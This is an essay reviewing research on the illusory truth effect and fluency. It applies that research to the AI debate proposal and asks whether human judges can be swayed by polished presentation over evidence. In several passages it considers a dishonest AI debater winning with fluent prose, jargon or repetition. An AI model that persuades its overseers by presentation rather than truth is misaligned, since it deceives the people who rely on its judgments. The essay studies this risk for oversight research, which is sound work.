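# Fluency and the judgment of claims that the judge cannot verify

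## Fluency, repetition and the judge in an AI debate

Processing fluency is the felt ease of reading, understanding or recalling something. Psychologists study it partly because people treat that ease as a clue to whether a statement is true. A statement, whether true or false, is easier to read in dark print on a white page than in pale grey print, and in short sentences with common words than in long sentences with rare ones. It is also easier to take in when the reader has met it before.

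Psychologists have run experiments on the illusory truth effect for nearly five decades. In this effect, people rate a statement as truer after they have met it before, whether it is true or false. Someone who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia has better evidence than how easily "Sydney" comes to mind, but someone who doesn't know may rely on that ease. If so, the people most at risk would be those who must judge matters beyond human expertise. A proposal called debate would put the human supervisors of AI systems in that position.

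### The repetition experiment

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) gave the first demonstration in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*. They asked people to rate how certain they were that each of 60 statements was true or false. The statements covered politics, sports, the arts and similar fields, and were chosen to be plausible but unfamiliar to most college students. *That's just like, your opinion, man*, a later paper on repetition and opinions, reproduces one of the true statements, that in Malaysia the wife of a man jailed for drunkenness goes to jail with him. One of the false statements was that divorce exists only in technically advanced societies. Participants rated the statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. Some statements appeared in every session and others only once. Ratings of the repeated statements rose, whether they were true or false, while ratings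 of the others did not change, which rules out a general drift towards answering "true" as people got used to the task.

Most later experiments have three phases, as described in *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect* (Zajdler and Schnuerch, 2026). In the exposure phase, participants read a series of statements, sort them by topic or rate how interesting they are. The retention phase lasts from a few minutes, with a filler task, to several weeks. In the judgment phase, participants rate the truth of a list of statements, half old ones from the exposure phase and half new ones. According to *The truth revisited*, a reanalysis of eight such data sets, the scale often runs from 1 ("definitely false") to 6 ("definitely true"). The truth effect is the average rating of the old statements minus that of the new ones. A participant who gives the old statements 4.1 on average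 and the new ones 3.7 shows an effect of 0.4 scale points.

Hasher and colleagues measured something slightly different. *The truth about the truth* (Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues, 2010) distinguishes two criteria. The within-items criterion compares a statement's ratings at the first and second encounters. The between-items criterion compares the ratings of old and new statements in the same session. The between-items criterion has since become the usual one, and it tends to give larger effects.

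The standard explanation of the result is fluency. As Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, an earlier encounter makes a statement easier to process, and people mistake the extra ease for a sign of truth. In support, they cite work in which the effect reversed once participants had come to associate ease with falsehood. According to a newer account, the referential theory, repetition strengthens the links in memory between the concepts a statement mentions, and people judge a statement truer when those concepts are coherently linked. The two accounts may both be right, but how much each contributes matters for debate. Polished prose makes an unfamiliar claim easier to read without any earlier encounter to build up those links. The more of the repetition effect that comes from the links, the less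 anyone can infer from repetition experiments about how much polish affects judgments of truth.

### The size of the effect

Ye and colleagues pooled 366 effect sizes from 182 studies with 31,184 participants, dating from 1977 to 2025. Their overall estimate is a Hedges' g of 0.37, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.44. Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of the scores around their average), with a slight adjustment for small samples. Dividing by the spread makes results from six-point scales and hundred-point sliders comparable. A g of 0.37 means that repeated statements score on average a little over a third of a standard deviation higher than new ones, which psychologists conventionally call a small effect. If the scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one participant's average for repeated statements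 would exceed another participant's average for new statements about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if repetition had no effect.

Lesche and Stump (2026), in *Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)*, collected individual judgments from experiments on the effect of repetition. *An overview of TED*, the running analysis on the database's website, covers 112,399 true-or-false judgments by 1,576 people and finds that repetition multiplies the odds of a "true" verdict by 1.79. For a typical person and a typical statement, repetition raises the share of "true" verdicts from about 50% to about 65%. The average effect in log-odds is 0.58, with a standard deviation between people of 0.72, which would leave roughly one person in five with no effect or a reversed one. The database includes only experiments with open data, so it is not a representative sample of the field.

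The estimate of 0.37 includes a correction, because small studies in this literature report larger effects than big ones, a pattern that arises when small studies with disappointing results stay unpublished. Henderson, Westwood and Simons (2021), in *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*, had already found reason to suspect this. Of the 129 studies that reported a test of the overall effect, 124 (96%) reported a positive result, a rate that would require far more statistical power than psychology experiments usually have. Ye and colleagues modelled how effect size varies with a study's imprecision and took the value that the model predicts for a perfectly precise study. The pooled estimate before this correction was 0.57, according to their *Supplementary Information*. They warn that the method is less accurate when studies differ from one another as much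 as these do. They also had to fill in many missing standard deviations and correlations, and the corrected estimate ranges from 0.35 to 0.44 depending on how this is done.

Dechêne and colleagues analyzed 51 studies and estimated the effect at 0.50 on the between-items criterion and 0.39 on the within-items criterion. Ye and colleagues left out within-items comparisons, so their estimate of 0.37 should be compared with the 0.50. Theirs is lower because they corrected for missing studies, which Dechêne and colleagues did not do. Without that correction, their estimate is slightly higher than 0.50, so the difference does not show that the effect has shrunk over the years.

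The effect also varies widely between kinds of experiment. Ye and colleagues put g at 0.41 for ordinary declarative statements and 0.17 for news headlines. The task in the exposure phase matters more. When participants only read or heard the statements, g was 0.47, but it fell to 0.10, with a confidence interval that includes zero, when they had to judge the truth of each statement at first sight. Being asked to judge may prompt people to recall what they know and so rely less on fluency. Henderson and colleagues raise another possibility, that people who have already rated a statement try to be consistent when they see it again. Either way, the finding is relevant to debate, where the judge's task from the first line is to decide who is right. The reduction appears mainly when the second rating follows soon after the first, and it fades after about two days, but a judge who reads a debate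 and rules on it in one sitting is well within that period.

### What the experiments have in common

How far these numbers carry over to other settings depends on what the experimenters did. Henderson and colleagues catalogued 181 studies from 93 articles and theses, and found them rather similar. Three quarters used trivia statements. More than half recruited students, and every published study came from one of twelve Western countries. In 85% of the studies, participants saw each statement once in the exposure phase, and in 82% the statement was repeated word for word. Most studies held exposure and test in the same session. In the experiments that *An overview of TED* covers, the average gap was under four minutes when both phases fell on the same day.

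Only 15 of the 181 studies, or 8%, checked whether participants already knew the answers. Most of the others relied on the assumption that participants would not know obscure trivia. That assumption is shaky, since Henderson and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants correctly answered 36% of the items that a standard list classed as unknown. An average over 182 studies therefore mostly describes people who did not know the answers, but it also includes an uncertain number of cases in which they did.

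Some of these habits suit an AI debate better than they suit the spread of rumours, which takes weeks and many retellings. A debate judge meets the same claim again within minutes, often in different words. Repeating the gist seems to increase belief at least as much as repeating the exact wording (g = 0.63 against 0.36), though the higher figure rests on only 16 effect sizes and the difference is not statistically significant. However, the trivia statements used in these studies are single sentences that nobody defends or attacks, while a debater gives reasons for a claim and the opponent has every incentive to find fault with them.

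### Debate and the argument from fluency

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to the same question, taking turns to make their case and attack the other's, and a human judge picks the winner. Debate is meant to address a weakness in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce what they prefer. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that people's preferences can follow length, flattery or confidence, so a model may learn to please its raters at the expense of accuracy. The problem gets worse as questions get harder and raters become less able to spot mistakes. Debate gives the job of finding mistakes to a second AI system, which wins by exposing them. The judge then has to follow an argument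 about the answer, which may be much easier than working the answer out. Debate relies on the assumption that a true position is easier to defend under attack than a false one.

The research on fluency suggests an argument against relying on human judges in this role. It has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Fluency sways verdicts most when the judge lacks knowledge. Psychologists long assumed that repetition works only on ambiguous statements, which would make this close to a truism. But Udry and Barber (2024), in *The illusory truth effect*, report that repetition raises belief even in claims that contradict what people already know. Their finding does not refute the premise, because an effect can be present in both cases and larger in one. What would refute it is an effect of the same size, or a larger one, on claims whose answer the judge knows. The comparison by Ye and colleagues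 of true, false and non-verifiable statements offers the premise no support (g of 0.46, 0.33 and 0.31, with no significant differences), but it is a poor test. Their non-verifiable items were opinions and meaningless sentences, which nobody can settle, and not facts that some people know and others do not.

2. Judges of superhuman-domain claims lack the relevant knowledge. A superhuman-domain claim is one on a matter where AI systems are more competent than any available human judge. It may seem to follow from the definition that the judge cannot verify such a claim, that is, settle it by their own knowledge, reasoning or test, without relying on who says it or how it is put. It does not follow. Someone who could never find the two prime factors of a very large number can still multiply two proposed factors and see whether they give the right product. The premise fails wherever checking an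 answer is that much easier than finding it.

3. The debate does not supply enough of what is missing. A judge may start out ignorant and still learn what they need from the exchange, if each side forces the other down to points that a layperson can check. Formal work on debate sets out assumptions under which that should happen. The premise is false if real judges, starting without the knowledge, reach the right answer reliably after a debate, and go on doing so when the wrong side is the better presented. Liu and colleagues have some evidence for the premise. They had 369 people judge debates about detective puzzles, in some of which one side used rhetorical devices such as jargon or extra length, and those devices moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average. Detective puzzles are not beyond human expertise, however, and the researchers had kept only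 those manipulated debates that had already shifted the verdict of at least one AI judge.

4. Therefore human judges of superhuman-domain claims are highly susceptible to fluency. To be susceptible, in this sense, is to give a different verdict when the presentation changes and the evidence does not.

Even if all three premises are true, the word "highly" does not follow from them. An influence can be strongest among judges who don't know the answer and still be weak. In the repetition experiments, participants mostly did not know the answers, and the average effect was small. Supporting the conclusion requires measuring how much presentation changes verdicts in debates of the relevant kind.

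It also needs a difference in fluency between the two sides. Lesche and Stump cite earlier experiments in which the truth effect appeared reliably only when participants saw easy and less easy statements together. Ye and colleagues found no clear difference between mixed and unmixed designs, but they had just five effect sizes from experiments in which one group rated only repeated statements and another only new ones. If the effect depends on contrast, the advantages of two equally polished debaters would largely cancel out, and the danger would be in debates where one side writes better or repeats itself more.

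A judge who is swayed by fluency can still reach the right verdict. Zajdler and Schnuerch note that relying on repetition is generally reasonable, because people tend to come across a true statement more often than any one of its many false alternatives. In a debate, a judge who follows fluency will do well if the honest side is usually easier to follow, but badly if a dishonest debater can make a false answer just as easy to understand.

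## What it means for fluency to dominate a judgment

The argument against human judges starts from the premise that fluency sways verdicts most when the judge lacks knowledge. A stronger version is that fluency "dominates" an uninformed judge. "Dominates" can mean at least three things, and each needs different evidence.

The claim that fluency dominates an uninformed judge's decisions can mean three things. It can mean that the same gain in fluency moves an uninformed judge further towards "true" than an informed one, that this gain changes more of the uninformed judge's decisions, or that fluency makes up a larger share of everything that influences the uninformed judge. These are easy to confuse because greater sensitivity to fluency would usually bring the other two effects with it. But fluency can change more of a judge's decisions, and make up a larger share of the influences on them,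 even when the judge is no more sensitive to it than anyone else.

Log-odds are a scale on which influences on a judgment add up. The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1-p), so a probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% about 1, and 5% about -2.9. When someone combines independent pieces of evidence by the rules of probability, each piece adds or subtracts its own amount on this scale. Sensitivity to fluency is the amount that a given gain in fluency adds to the log-odds.

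### When fluency always adds the same amount

Suppose that fluency always adds 0.4 to the log-odds that a judge calls a claim true, whatever the judge knows. This multiplies the odds by about 1.49. If 50% of judges would otherwise call an uncertain claim true, the odds rise from 1 to 1 to 1.49 to 1, or about 60%. If 5% would otherwise call an implausible claim true, the odds rise from 1 to 19 to 1.49 to 19, or about 7%. Fluency therefore adds about ten "true" verdicts per hundred for the uncertain claim and only about two for the implausible one, even though sensitivity to fluency is the same in both cases.

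The contrast is sharper for a single judge who always picks the answer that seems more likely. A push of 0.4 changes that judge's verdict only if the judge initially gave the claim a probability between about 40% and 50%. A judge who starts at 5% would need a push more than seven times as large. Riesthuis and Woods reason similarly in *That's just like, your opinion, man*, treating a rise of 0.2 points on a seven-point scale as worth detecting. Such a rise is small, but it can move a statement from the middle of the scale to the "true" side.

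The same fixed shift can also make up different shares of the total. Fluency's share is the size of its contribution divided by the summed sizes of all contributions. If a judge's knowledge contributes -3.6 and fluency contributes 0.4, fluency's share is 0.4 out of 4, or 10%. If knowledge contributes only -0.1, the share is 0.4 out of 0.5, or 80%. The share is larger in the second case only because knowledge contributes less. A shift of this size outweighs everything else only for a judge who would otherwise put the probability that the claim is true between about 40% and 60%.

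### When the judge adjusts to what is available

A judge might instead rely more on fluency when there is little else to go on. A standard way to model this treats knowledge and fluency as two noisy readings of the same quantity, here how strongly the claim leans towards being true. The precision of a reading is one divided by the variance of its errors, so a reading with small errors has high precision. If the errors are independent and neither reading leans systematically one way, the most accurate weighted average gives each reading a weight in proportion to its precision:

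weight of fluency = precision of fluency / (precision of fluency + precision of knowledge)

Suppose fluency has a precision of 1. For a well-informed judge whose knowledge has a precision of 9, the weight of fluency is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. For a judge whose knowledge has a precision of only 0.25, it is 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8. If repetition raises the fluency reading by 0.5 units of log-odds, the informed judge's estimate rises by 0.05 and the uninformed judge's by 0.4. In this example, a judge who weights fluency this way is eight times as sensitive to it when uninformed. Whether it is sensible to use fluency this way depends on how well it tracks the truth.

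The weights of 0.1 and 0.8 equal the shares in the fixed-shift example. Someone who knew only that fluency accounts for 10% of an expert's judgment and 80% of a novice's could not tell which of the two examples described these judges.

### What would tell the two cases apart

Both judges raise the uncertain claim from 50% to about 60%. If solid knowledge is what makes the other claim implausible, the judge with the fixed shift raises it from 5% to 7.3%, while the adjusting judge raises it only to 5.2%. To distinguish the two, an experimenter needs statements that people find very plausible or very implausible as well as the usual ambiguous ones. The experimenter also has to compare the effects in log-odds or on a similar scale, because percentages would show a larger effect for ambiguous statements under either account.

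To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of statements judged true, at the conventional significance threshold, an experimenter needs roughly 400 independent judgments of new statements and 400 of repeated ones. Detecting a rise from 5% to 7.3% takes about 1,700 of each. A small experiment on absurd statements will therefore often find no effect, even if repetition affects them as strongly as any others.

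Plausibility is also only a stand-in for knowledge. Half of a group may call a statement true because nobody has any idea, or because half are sure it is true and the other half are sure it is false. A judge can also have excellent grounds for putting a claim at 50%, such as the claim that a fair coin will land heads. The adjusting judge responds to how precise the knowledge is, not to whether it favors true or false. Experiments that vary only the plausibility of statements can therefore test the fixed shift fairly directly, but they test the adjusting judge only insofar as people have firmer knowledge about very plausible or very implausible statements than about those in between. That is probably the case for most statements about elephants and the shape of the Earth.

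### Fake headlines and a square Earth

Pennycook, Cannon and Rand (2018), in *Prior Exposure Increases Perceived Accuracy of Fake News*, showed participants real fake-news headlines as they had appeared on Facebook. Participants rated headlines as more accurate if they had seen them once before, both within the same session and a week later. This happened even when a headline was labeled as contested by fact-checkers, and even though participants found the headlines hard to believe overall. One headline was that Donald Trump would ban all television shows that promote gay activity. Only 5% of participants rated it accurate on first reading, and a single earlier exposure doubled that share.

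A rise from 5% to 10% is a shift of 0.75 in log-odds. The average shift in the Truth Effect Database, which consists mostly of more ordinary material, is 0.58. If people were much less sensitive to fluency when they had good grounds for disbelief, belief in this headline should have risen by far less than that average. But this is a single headline, and writers tend to choose striking examples.

Pennycook and colleagues, however, found that repetition had no effect on the judged truth of absurd claims such as "The Earth is a perfect square". They concluded that the illusory truth effect does not occur when a claim is extremely implausible, but that slight plausibility is enough for repetition to work. This looks like evidence that a judge ignores fluency once their knowledge is firm enough.

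The fixed shift offers another explanation. If one person in 200 calls an absurd statement true, a shift of 0.4 in log-odds would add about one more "true" verdict in every 400 judgments, too few for an ordinary experiment to detect. Rating scales have a similar problem. In a follow-up, eight such statements received average ratings between 1.02 and 1.11 on a four-point scale that began at 1. Nearly everyone had chosen the lowest point, and a person's belief could rise a good deal before they chose the next one.

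### The simulation of a constant shift

Fazio, Rand and Pennycook worked out this second explanation in 2019 with a simulation and an experiment. In *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) turned the simulation into a formal model and fitted it to data.

In the simulation, every statement has a plausibility between -1 and 2. Each time a simulated participant judges a new statement, the computer draws a number from a bell curve centred on that plausibility, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the number exceeds 0.5, the participant judges the statement "true". Repetition raises the centre of the curve by a fixed amount, and the researchers tried 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. They made 100,000 draws for each statement and compared the share of "true" verdicts with and without repetition.

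This difference formed an upside-down U when plotted against the average share of "true" verdicts. The effect was largest for statements that people called true about half the time, and it almost vanished for those they called true almost always or almost never. Repetition had moved every bell curve by the same distance, so the upside-down U came entirely from converting an unlimited inner scale into a choice between two answers.

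Fazio and colleagues also simulated three alternatives, in which the shift grew with plausibility, shrank with plausibility, or was largest for statements in the middle. A constant shift puts the top of the hump at 50%, while the alternatives move it to one side. To see where the top fell in real judgments, they recruited about 500 people online and chose 80 statements, eight from each tenth of the range between "almost nobody believes it" and "almost everybody does". Participants rated how interesting 40 of the statements were and then judged all 80 as true or not true. Repetition raised the share of "true" verdicts from 48% to 52% overall. The top of the hump was at 53%, with a 95% confidence interval from 49% to 59%. Since the interval includes 50%, they concluded their results were consistent with a constant shift.

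### Four models compared

Aktepe and Heck accepted the idea but found the test weak. The alternative that matters most for an uninformed judge is the middle-peak model, a mathematical form of the sensitivity claim in which repetition most affects statements of medium plausibility. For a small shift, the model predicts a peak at 55%, well inside the confidence interval. When Aktepe and Heck ran the original test on artificial data generated from this model, it ruled out a peak at 50% in only 12% of data sets for the smallest shift and 39% for the next smallest. An experimenter using the test could easily have missed a true difference in sensitivity.

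They therefore fitted all four models to the individual judgments, allowing for differences in how often participants say "true" and in how much repetition affects each statement. They compared the models using Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are under one model than under another. In the 2019 experiment, the constant shift was favored over the middle-peak model by a factor of 56 and over the other two by more than 1,000. In an independent experiment by Nadarevic and colleagues, it was favored over the middle-peak model by a factor of more than 1,000.

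A Bayes factor depends partly on which effect sizes are treated as likely under each model before seeing the data. Aktepe and Heck adjusted these assumptions so that the average expected effect was about the same in all four models, which seems fair. When they instead used identical assumptions for every model, the constant-shift model's advantage over the middle-peak model in the 2019 data nearly disappeared. It fell to between 1.1 and 1.8 for most of the assumptions they tried, and in one case the middle-peak model was favored by a little over two to one. In the data of Nadarevic and colleagues, the advantage stayed above 100 throughout. Aktepe and Heck also tested how well each model predicted judgments left out of the fitting in that experiment. The constant-shift model again did best, though its lead over the middle-peak model was less than twice the standard error. The evidence for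 a constant shift therefore comes mainly from the experiment by Nadarevic and colleagues. The 2019 data also support it if one accepts the adjusted assumptions.

In the simulation, the shift is constant on a probit scale, which expresses a probability as a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Probits are nearly proportional to log-odds for middling probabilities, but the two diverge towards the extremes. In the experiment by Nadarevic and colleagues, the fitted shift was 0.162 on the simulation's scale, or about a third of a standard deviation. For a typical participant and statement, that shift gives the following results.

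| "True" verdicts when new | "True" verdicts when repeated | Rise in percentage points | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62.7% | 12.7 | 0.52 |
| 5% | 9.3% | 4.3 | 0.67 |
| 1% | 2.3% | 1.3 | 0.83 |

In percentage points, repetition has about ten times as much effect on the uncertain statement as on the one that almost nobody believes. In probit units, the effect is the same for all three statements. In log-odds, it is largest for the least plausible statement, which is the reverse of what the sensitivity claim predicts. Aktepe and Heck note that experiments cannot establish the exact shape of the curve that links inner belief to verdicts, so the choice between probit units and log-odds is partly a matter of convention. Log-odds suit a question about how a judge combines influences because independent pieces of evidence add up on that scale. On both scales, there is no sign that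 repetition affects uncertain statements more.

### A finer scale for absurd statements

If the effect on absurd statements exists but is too small to see, a more sensitive measure should reveal it. Lacassagne, Béna and Corneille (2022), in *Is Earth a Perfect Square?*, took the 16 least plausible statements from the 2019 experiment, among them "Elephants run faster than cheetahs". The 232 participants saw half of these statements five times each, in random order, while rating how interesting each one was. They then rated the truth of all 16 on a scale from -50 ("definitely false") to +50 ("definitely true").

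The average rating was -43.57 for new statements and -41.21 for repeated ones. Repetition therefore does affect ratings of highly implausible statements, contrary to the 2018 conclusion, but five exposures raised the average by only 2.4 points on a hundred-point scale and left it far on the "false" side.

The apparent size of this effect again depends on the scale. Lacassagne and colleagues report 0.28 standard deviations, not much below the average of 0.37 for the whole literature. A small difference in ratings produced this figure because most people stayed near the bottom of the scale, so the spread was also small. Reading the ratings as probabilities from 0 to 100% gives averages of 6.4% and 8.8%, a shift of about 0.34 in log-odds. That is close to the fixed-shift example, in which a claim at 5% rises to 7%. It is smaller than the average of 0.58 in the Truth Effect Database, despite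 the five exposures, which might suggest that people are somewhat less sensitive to fluency when a statement is absurd. But the participants were not giving probabilities, so the conversion is too rough to be strong evidence.

Lacassagne and colleagues also found that only 53% of participants rated the repeated statements as truer. Another 19% showed no difference, with an average rating of -49.7 for both kinds, and 28% rated the repeated statements as less true. These figures probably exaggerate how much people differ. Each participant rated only eight new statements and eight different repeated ones, so chance alone would give some people a reversed effect. The 19% are harder to interpret. Their ratings were almost at the bottom of the hundred-point scale, where a fixed shift in belief might not show, but it may also be that repetition did not affect them.

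### Conspiracy theories, headlines and trivia

When repetition affects one type of statement more than another, the difference can come entirely from plausibility, even if it looks like a difference in how sensitive people are to familiarity. In an earlier experiment by Béna and colleagues, repetition affected trivia about four times as much as conspiracy theories. But participants also found the conspiracy theories less plausible to begin with, so their ratings were further from the middle of the scale. The smaller effect therefore doesn't show that people are on their guard against conspiracy theories and ignore how familiar they sound.

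In *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, Bowes and Fazio (2026) repeated the comparison with statements matched for plausibility. They paired 36 conspiracy theories with 36 false trivia statements whose average ratings in pretests differed by no more than 0.05 on a six-point scale. For example, they paired the claim that vaccines contain tiny mind-control devices with the claim that a hurricane is a cyclone that occurs over land. The 296 participants rated how interesting half of the statements were, then rated the truth of all 72.

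Repetition raised the average rating of conspiracy theories from 2.83 to 2.91 and that of trivia from 2.80 to 2.95. The difference between the two effects was not statistically significant in the planned analysis (p = 0.061). Matching the statements on initial belief reduced a fourfold gap to a roughly twofold one, and the remaining gap may be real or due to chance. A supplementary analysis of individual ratings found a small but significant difference (p = 0.044), and Bowes and Fazio calculate that they had only a 41% chance of detecting a difference of the size they observed. Their Bayesian analysis favoured equal effects, but only by a factor of 1.7. The experiment does show that much of an apparent difference in susceptibility can disappear once the statements start from the same level of belief.

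Ye and colleagues found a smaller effect for headlines than for standard statements. The difference was narrowly significant (p = 0.038) and rests on 43 effect sizes for headlines and 309 for standard statements. A third category, which they call "claims" and which covers mainly opinions, had the highest estimate (g = 0.47). But that estimate comes from only 12 effect sizes, with a confidence interval from 0.20 to 0.73, and it did not differ significantly from the estimate for either of the other categories.

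Ye and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference between headlines and trivia. One is that headlines are often implausible, whereas researchers usually choose trivia for being ambiguous, and many experimenters who used headlines did not select them that way. The other is that the look of a social media post may put readers on their guard. The categories in their analysis cannot separate these explanations because they record a statement's format, not how plausible participants found it. An implausible piece of trivia, for example, counts as a standard statement.

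According to the *Peer Review File*, the first version of the meta-analysis left out common-knowledge facts and opinions. Reviewers objected and asked whether repeating plainly false information also increases belief. Ye and colleagues then added the missing material, including highly implausible claims, but did not report a separate estimate for it. The largest synthesis of the field therefore contains no direct comparison between statements people can judge from knowledge and statements they cannot. Even if it did, differences in g would be hard to read as differences in sensitivity, because calculating g involves dividing by the spread of the ratings. This is another change of scale, and the spread tends to shrink when people are sure.

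### Which claim the evidence supports

The experiments support the claim about verdicts. In the 2019 experiment and in the data of Nadarevic and colleagues, repetition changed the most verdicts on statements that people called true about half the time, and very few on statements that people almost always or almost never called true. This support does not depend on which explanation of the hump is right, because the claim is about verdicts. The evidence on plausibility therefore favours the first premise of the argument from fluency if that premise is about verdicts, as its wording suggests.

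The claim about shares is probably true too, but only as a matter of arithmetic. If repetition contributes about the same amount everywhere, it makes up a larger part of the total wherever knowledge contributes less. The same would be true of any other constant influence on the judge, such as a habit of saying "true". A larger share is not necessarily a majority. With a shift of 0.58, the average in the Truth Effect Database, fluency outweighs everything else only if the judge would otherwise rate the claim between about 36% and 64% likely to be true.

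The claim about sensitivity has little support. The best-fitting model has a constant shift on the probit scale, which in log-odds is slightly larger for implausible statements than for uncertain ones. Work by Unkelbach and Greifeneder, cited by Lacassagne and colleagues, counts more directly against the adjusting judge. They gave participants advice about whether each statement was true and told them how often the adviser was correct, from 50% to 100% of the time. An adjusting judge should rely less on fluency as the adviser becomes more reliable. Participants did follow a reliable adviser more closely, but repetition raised their belief by about the same amount at every level of reliability.

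In an AI debate, fluency can dominate an uninformed judge's verdict even if the judge has no special weakness for good prose, because the judge has too little other evidence to outweigh it. Suppose the side defending the wrong answer has a fluency advantage worth 0.58 in log-odds. If the arguments leave judges evenly divided, that advantage cuts the share of right verdicts from 50% to 36%. If the arguments alone would have brought 95% of judges to the right answer, it cuts the share only to 91%. A debate can therefore protect its judges by giving them enough evidence of other kinds, even if they remain just as responsive to fluency.

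All of this assumes that a statement's average plausibility is a reasonable guide to what individual judges know. Fazio and colleagues warned that their pattern might change if one looked at statements that a particular participant finds implausible rather than statements that most people find implausible. The whole effect of repetition on an absurd statement's average rating could come from a few participants who are unsure about it, while repetition has no effect on those who know it is false. To rule that out, researchers have to find out what each participant knows.

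## Whether knowing the answer protects against repetition

For almost forty years, psychologists made the plausible assumption that repetition affects only ambiguous statements, but experiments that used only obscure statements could not test it. Hasher and colleagues chose statements that students were unlikely to know, most later researchers did the same, and Dechêne and colleagues still treated ambiguity as a condition of the effect in 2010. If the assumption were correct, someone who knows that the Pacific is the largest ocean would not begin to favor the Atlantic after reading twice that the Atlantic is the largest.

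### Testing what each participant knows

Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, directly tested the assumption that knowing the answer protects against repetition. They used the usual design, but half of the items were common knowledge.

The researchers measured knowledge in two ways. First, they used norms, which record how many people in an earlier group answered each question correctly. Because norms describe a group, a particular participant may not know a "known" item. The researchers therefore also gave participants a multiple-choice test on the same facts at the end of the session. This let them check whether repetition had affected even the statements that each participant could identify as false.

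Repetition raised belief in known and unknown statements on both measures of knowledge. The result from the individual test matters more because it concerns what each participant knew. In that experiment, people who could pick the right answer from a list still found the wrong one more believable if they had seen it before. Fazio, Brashier and colleagues called this failure to use stored knowledge "knowledge neglect". Fazio later found the effect again after changing when participants took the knowledge test, and Fazio and Sherry found it in children.

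### Two models of the same judgment

Knowledge neglect could arise if people consult their knowledge only when they haven't already judged a claim by its fluency. To test this, Fazio, Brashier and colleagues ran a second experiment and fitted two models to participants' "true" and "false" verdicts. Both models represent the steps leading to a verdict as a tree, with a probability for each branch. K is the probability that a person retrieves the relevant knowledge, which always leads to the right verdict. F is the probability that they rely on fluency, which always leads to "true". G is the probability that they guess "true" when they do neither.

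In the knowledge-first model, a person searches their memory and turns to fluency only if the search fails. They will call a false statement true only if they retrieve no knowledge and then either rely on fluency or guess wrong:

P("true") = (1-K)[F+(1-F)G]

In the fluency-first model, a person who relies on fluency says "true" without consulting their knowledge. Only when they do not rely on fluency do they search their memory, and only if that fails do they guess:

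P("true") = F+(1-F)(1-K)G

Suppose that people guess "true" half the time, so G is 0.5, and that repetition raises F from 0.1 to 0.2. The table shows how often people would then call a false statement true.

| Model and judge | New statement | Repeated statement | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-first, K = 0.8 | 11% | 12% | 1 |
| Fluency-first, K = 0.8 | 19% | 28% | 9 |
| Either model, K = 0 | 55% | 60% | 5 |

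The models make different predictions for well-informed judges but the same prediction for a judge who knows nothing. When K is zero, the judge has no knowledge to retrieve, so it doesn't matter whether they would have consulted it first or last.

The two models also make the same prediction for true statements, P("true") = 1-(1-K)(1-F)(1-G). Knowledge and fluency both lead to "true", so their order doesn't matter. Under either model, the well-informed judge in the example calls 91% of new true statements and 92% of repeated ones true. The models' predictions therefore differ only for falsehoods that people know something about.

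For such falsehoods, the fluency-first model predicts that repetition changes more verdicts among people who know the answer (9 percentage points) than among people who do not (5 points). People who know the answer would usually have said "false", so relying on fluency changes their verdict more often than it does for people who would have guessed "true" half the time anyway. The difference also appears in log-odds, where the shift is about 0.5 for people who know the answer and 0.2 for those who do not. Under the knowledge-first model, the shift for people who know the answer is only 0.1.

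The first premise of the argument from fluency is that fluency sways verdicts most when the judge lacks knowledge. This premise holds if the knowledge-first model is right, but fails for false statements if the fluency-first model is right. In this example, the fluency-first model gives the same 5-point rise whether or not the judge knows the answers, when averaged over equal numbers of true and false statements.

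Fazio, Brashier and colleagues found that their data fitted the fluency-first model but not the knowledge-first model. Calio, Nadarevic and Musch (2020) found the same in a laboratory experiment on warnings.

### Why the first comparison was unfair to knowledge

Shechter and Klauer (2025), in *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect*, and Schmidt and Heck (2026), in *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, both point out that the original knowledge-first model cannot separate fluency from guessing. In this model, a person who doesn't know the answer says "true" with probability F+(1-F)G, where F is the probability of relying on fluency and G is the probability of guessing "true" otherwise. The result is 0.55 if F is 0.1 and G is 0.5, but also if F is 0.25 and G is 0.4. Both pairs fit the data equally well, so an estimate of F cannot be interpreted without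 a further assumption. One solution is to set F to zero for new statements, so that for repeated statements it measures only what repetition adds.

The other fault, which distorted the comparison more, was the original models' assumption that people retrieve their knowledge equally often for the true and false versions of a fact. Shechter and Klauer argue that a true statement is the better reminder because it resembles what the reader has stored. In their example, the statement that nocturnal desert animals sleep during the day matches the reader's memory. The statement that they sleep during the night matches it less well, and a reader who does recall the fact must still notice the contradiction.

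Schmidt and Heck reanalyzed the 2015 data with separate values of K for true and false statements. The knowledge-first model then fitted well, with participants retrieving the relevant knowledge for 68% of the known truths but only 26% of the known falsehoods. The second figure is imprecise (95% confidence interval 5% to 48%). It also depends on the model, which can explain a repetition effect on known falsehoods only by assuming that people often failed to retrieve what they knew.

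There are independent reasons to think that participants did not always know the statements were false. According to Shechter and Klauer, an item could count as known in the 2015 norms if 60% of the earlier group had answered correctly. The individual test showed participants the right answer beside the wrong one, which makes the right one easier to recognize, but in the experiment they saw the false statement alone. Someone may pick "Pacific" from a list and still fail to think of it when they read a sentence about the Atlantic. This could be described as knowledge neglect, but the person would have failed to retrieve the answer, so fluency would not have had to override it.

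Shechter and Klauer then refitted both models to seven data sets from six papers, including both 2015 experiments. The original fluency-first model had usually fit better than the original knowledge-first model. Once they allowed knowledge to be harder to retrieve for false statements, the two models fit about equally well overall. The fluency-first model fit better in a study of children, and the knowledge-first model fit better in the 2019 experiment on plausibility. The existing evidence could not settle whether fluency or knowledge comes first.

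### Implausible falsehoods

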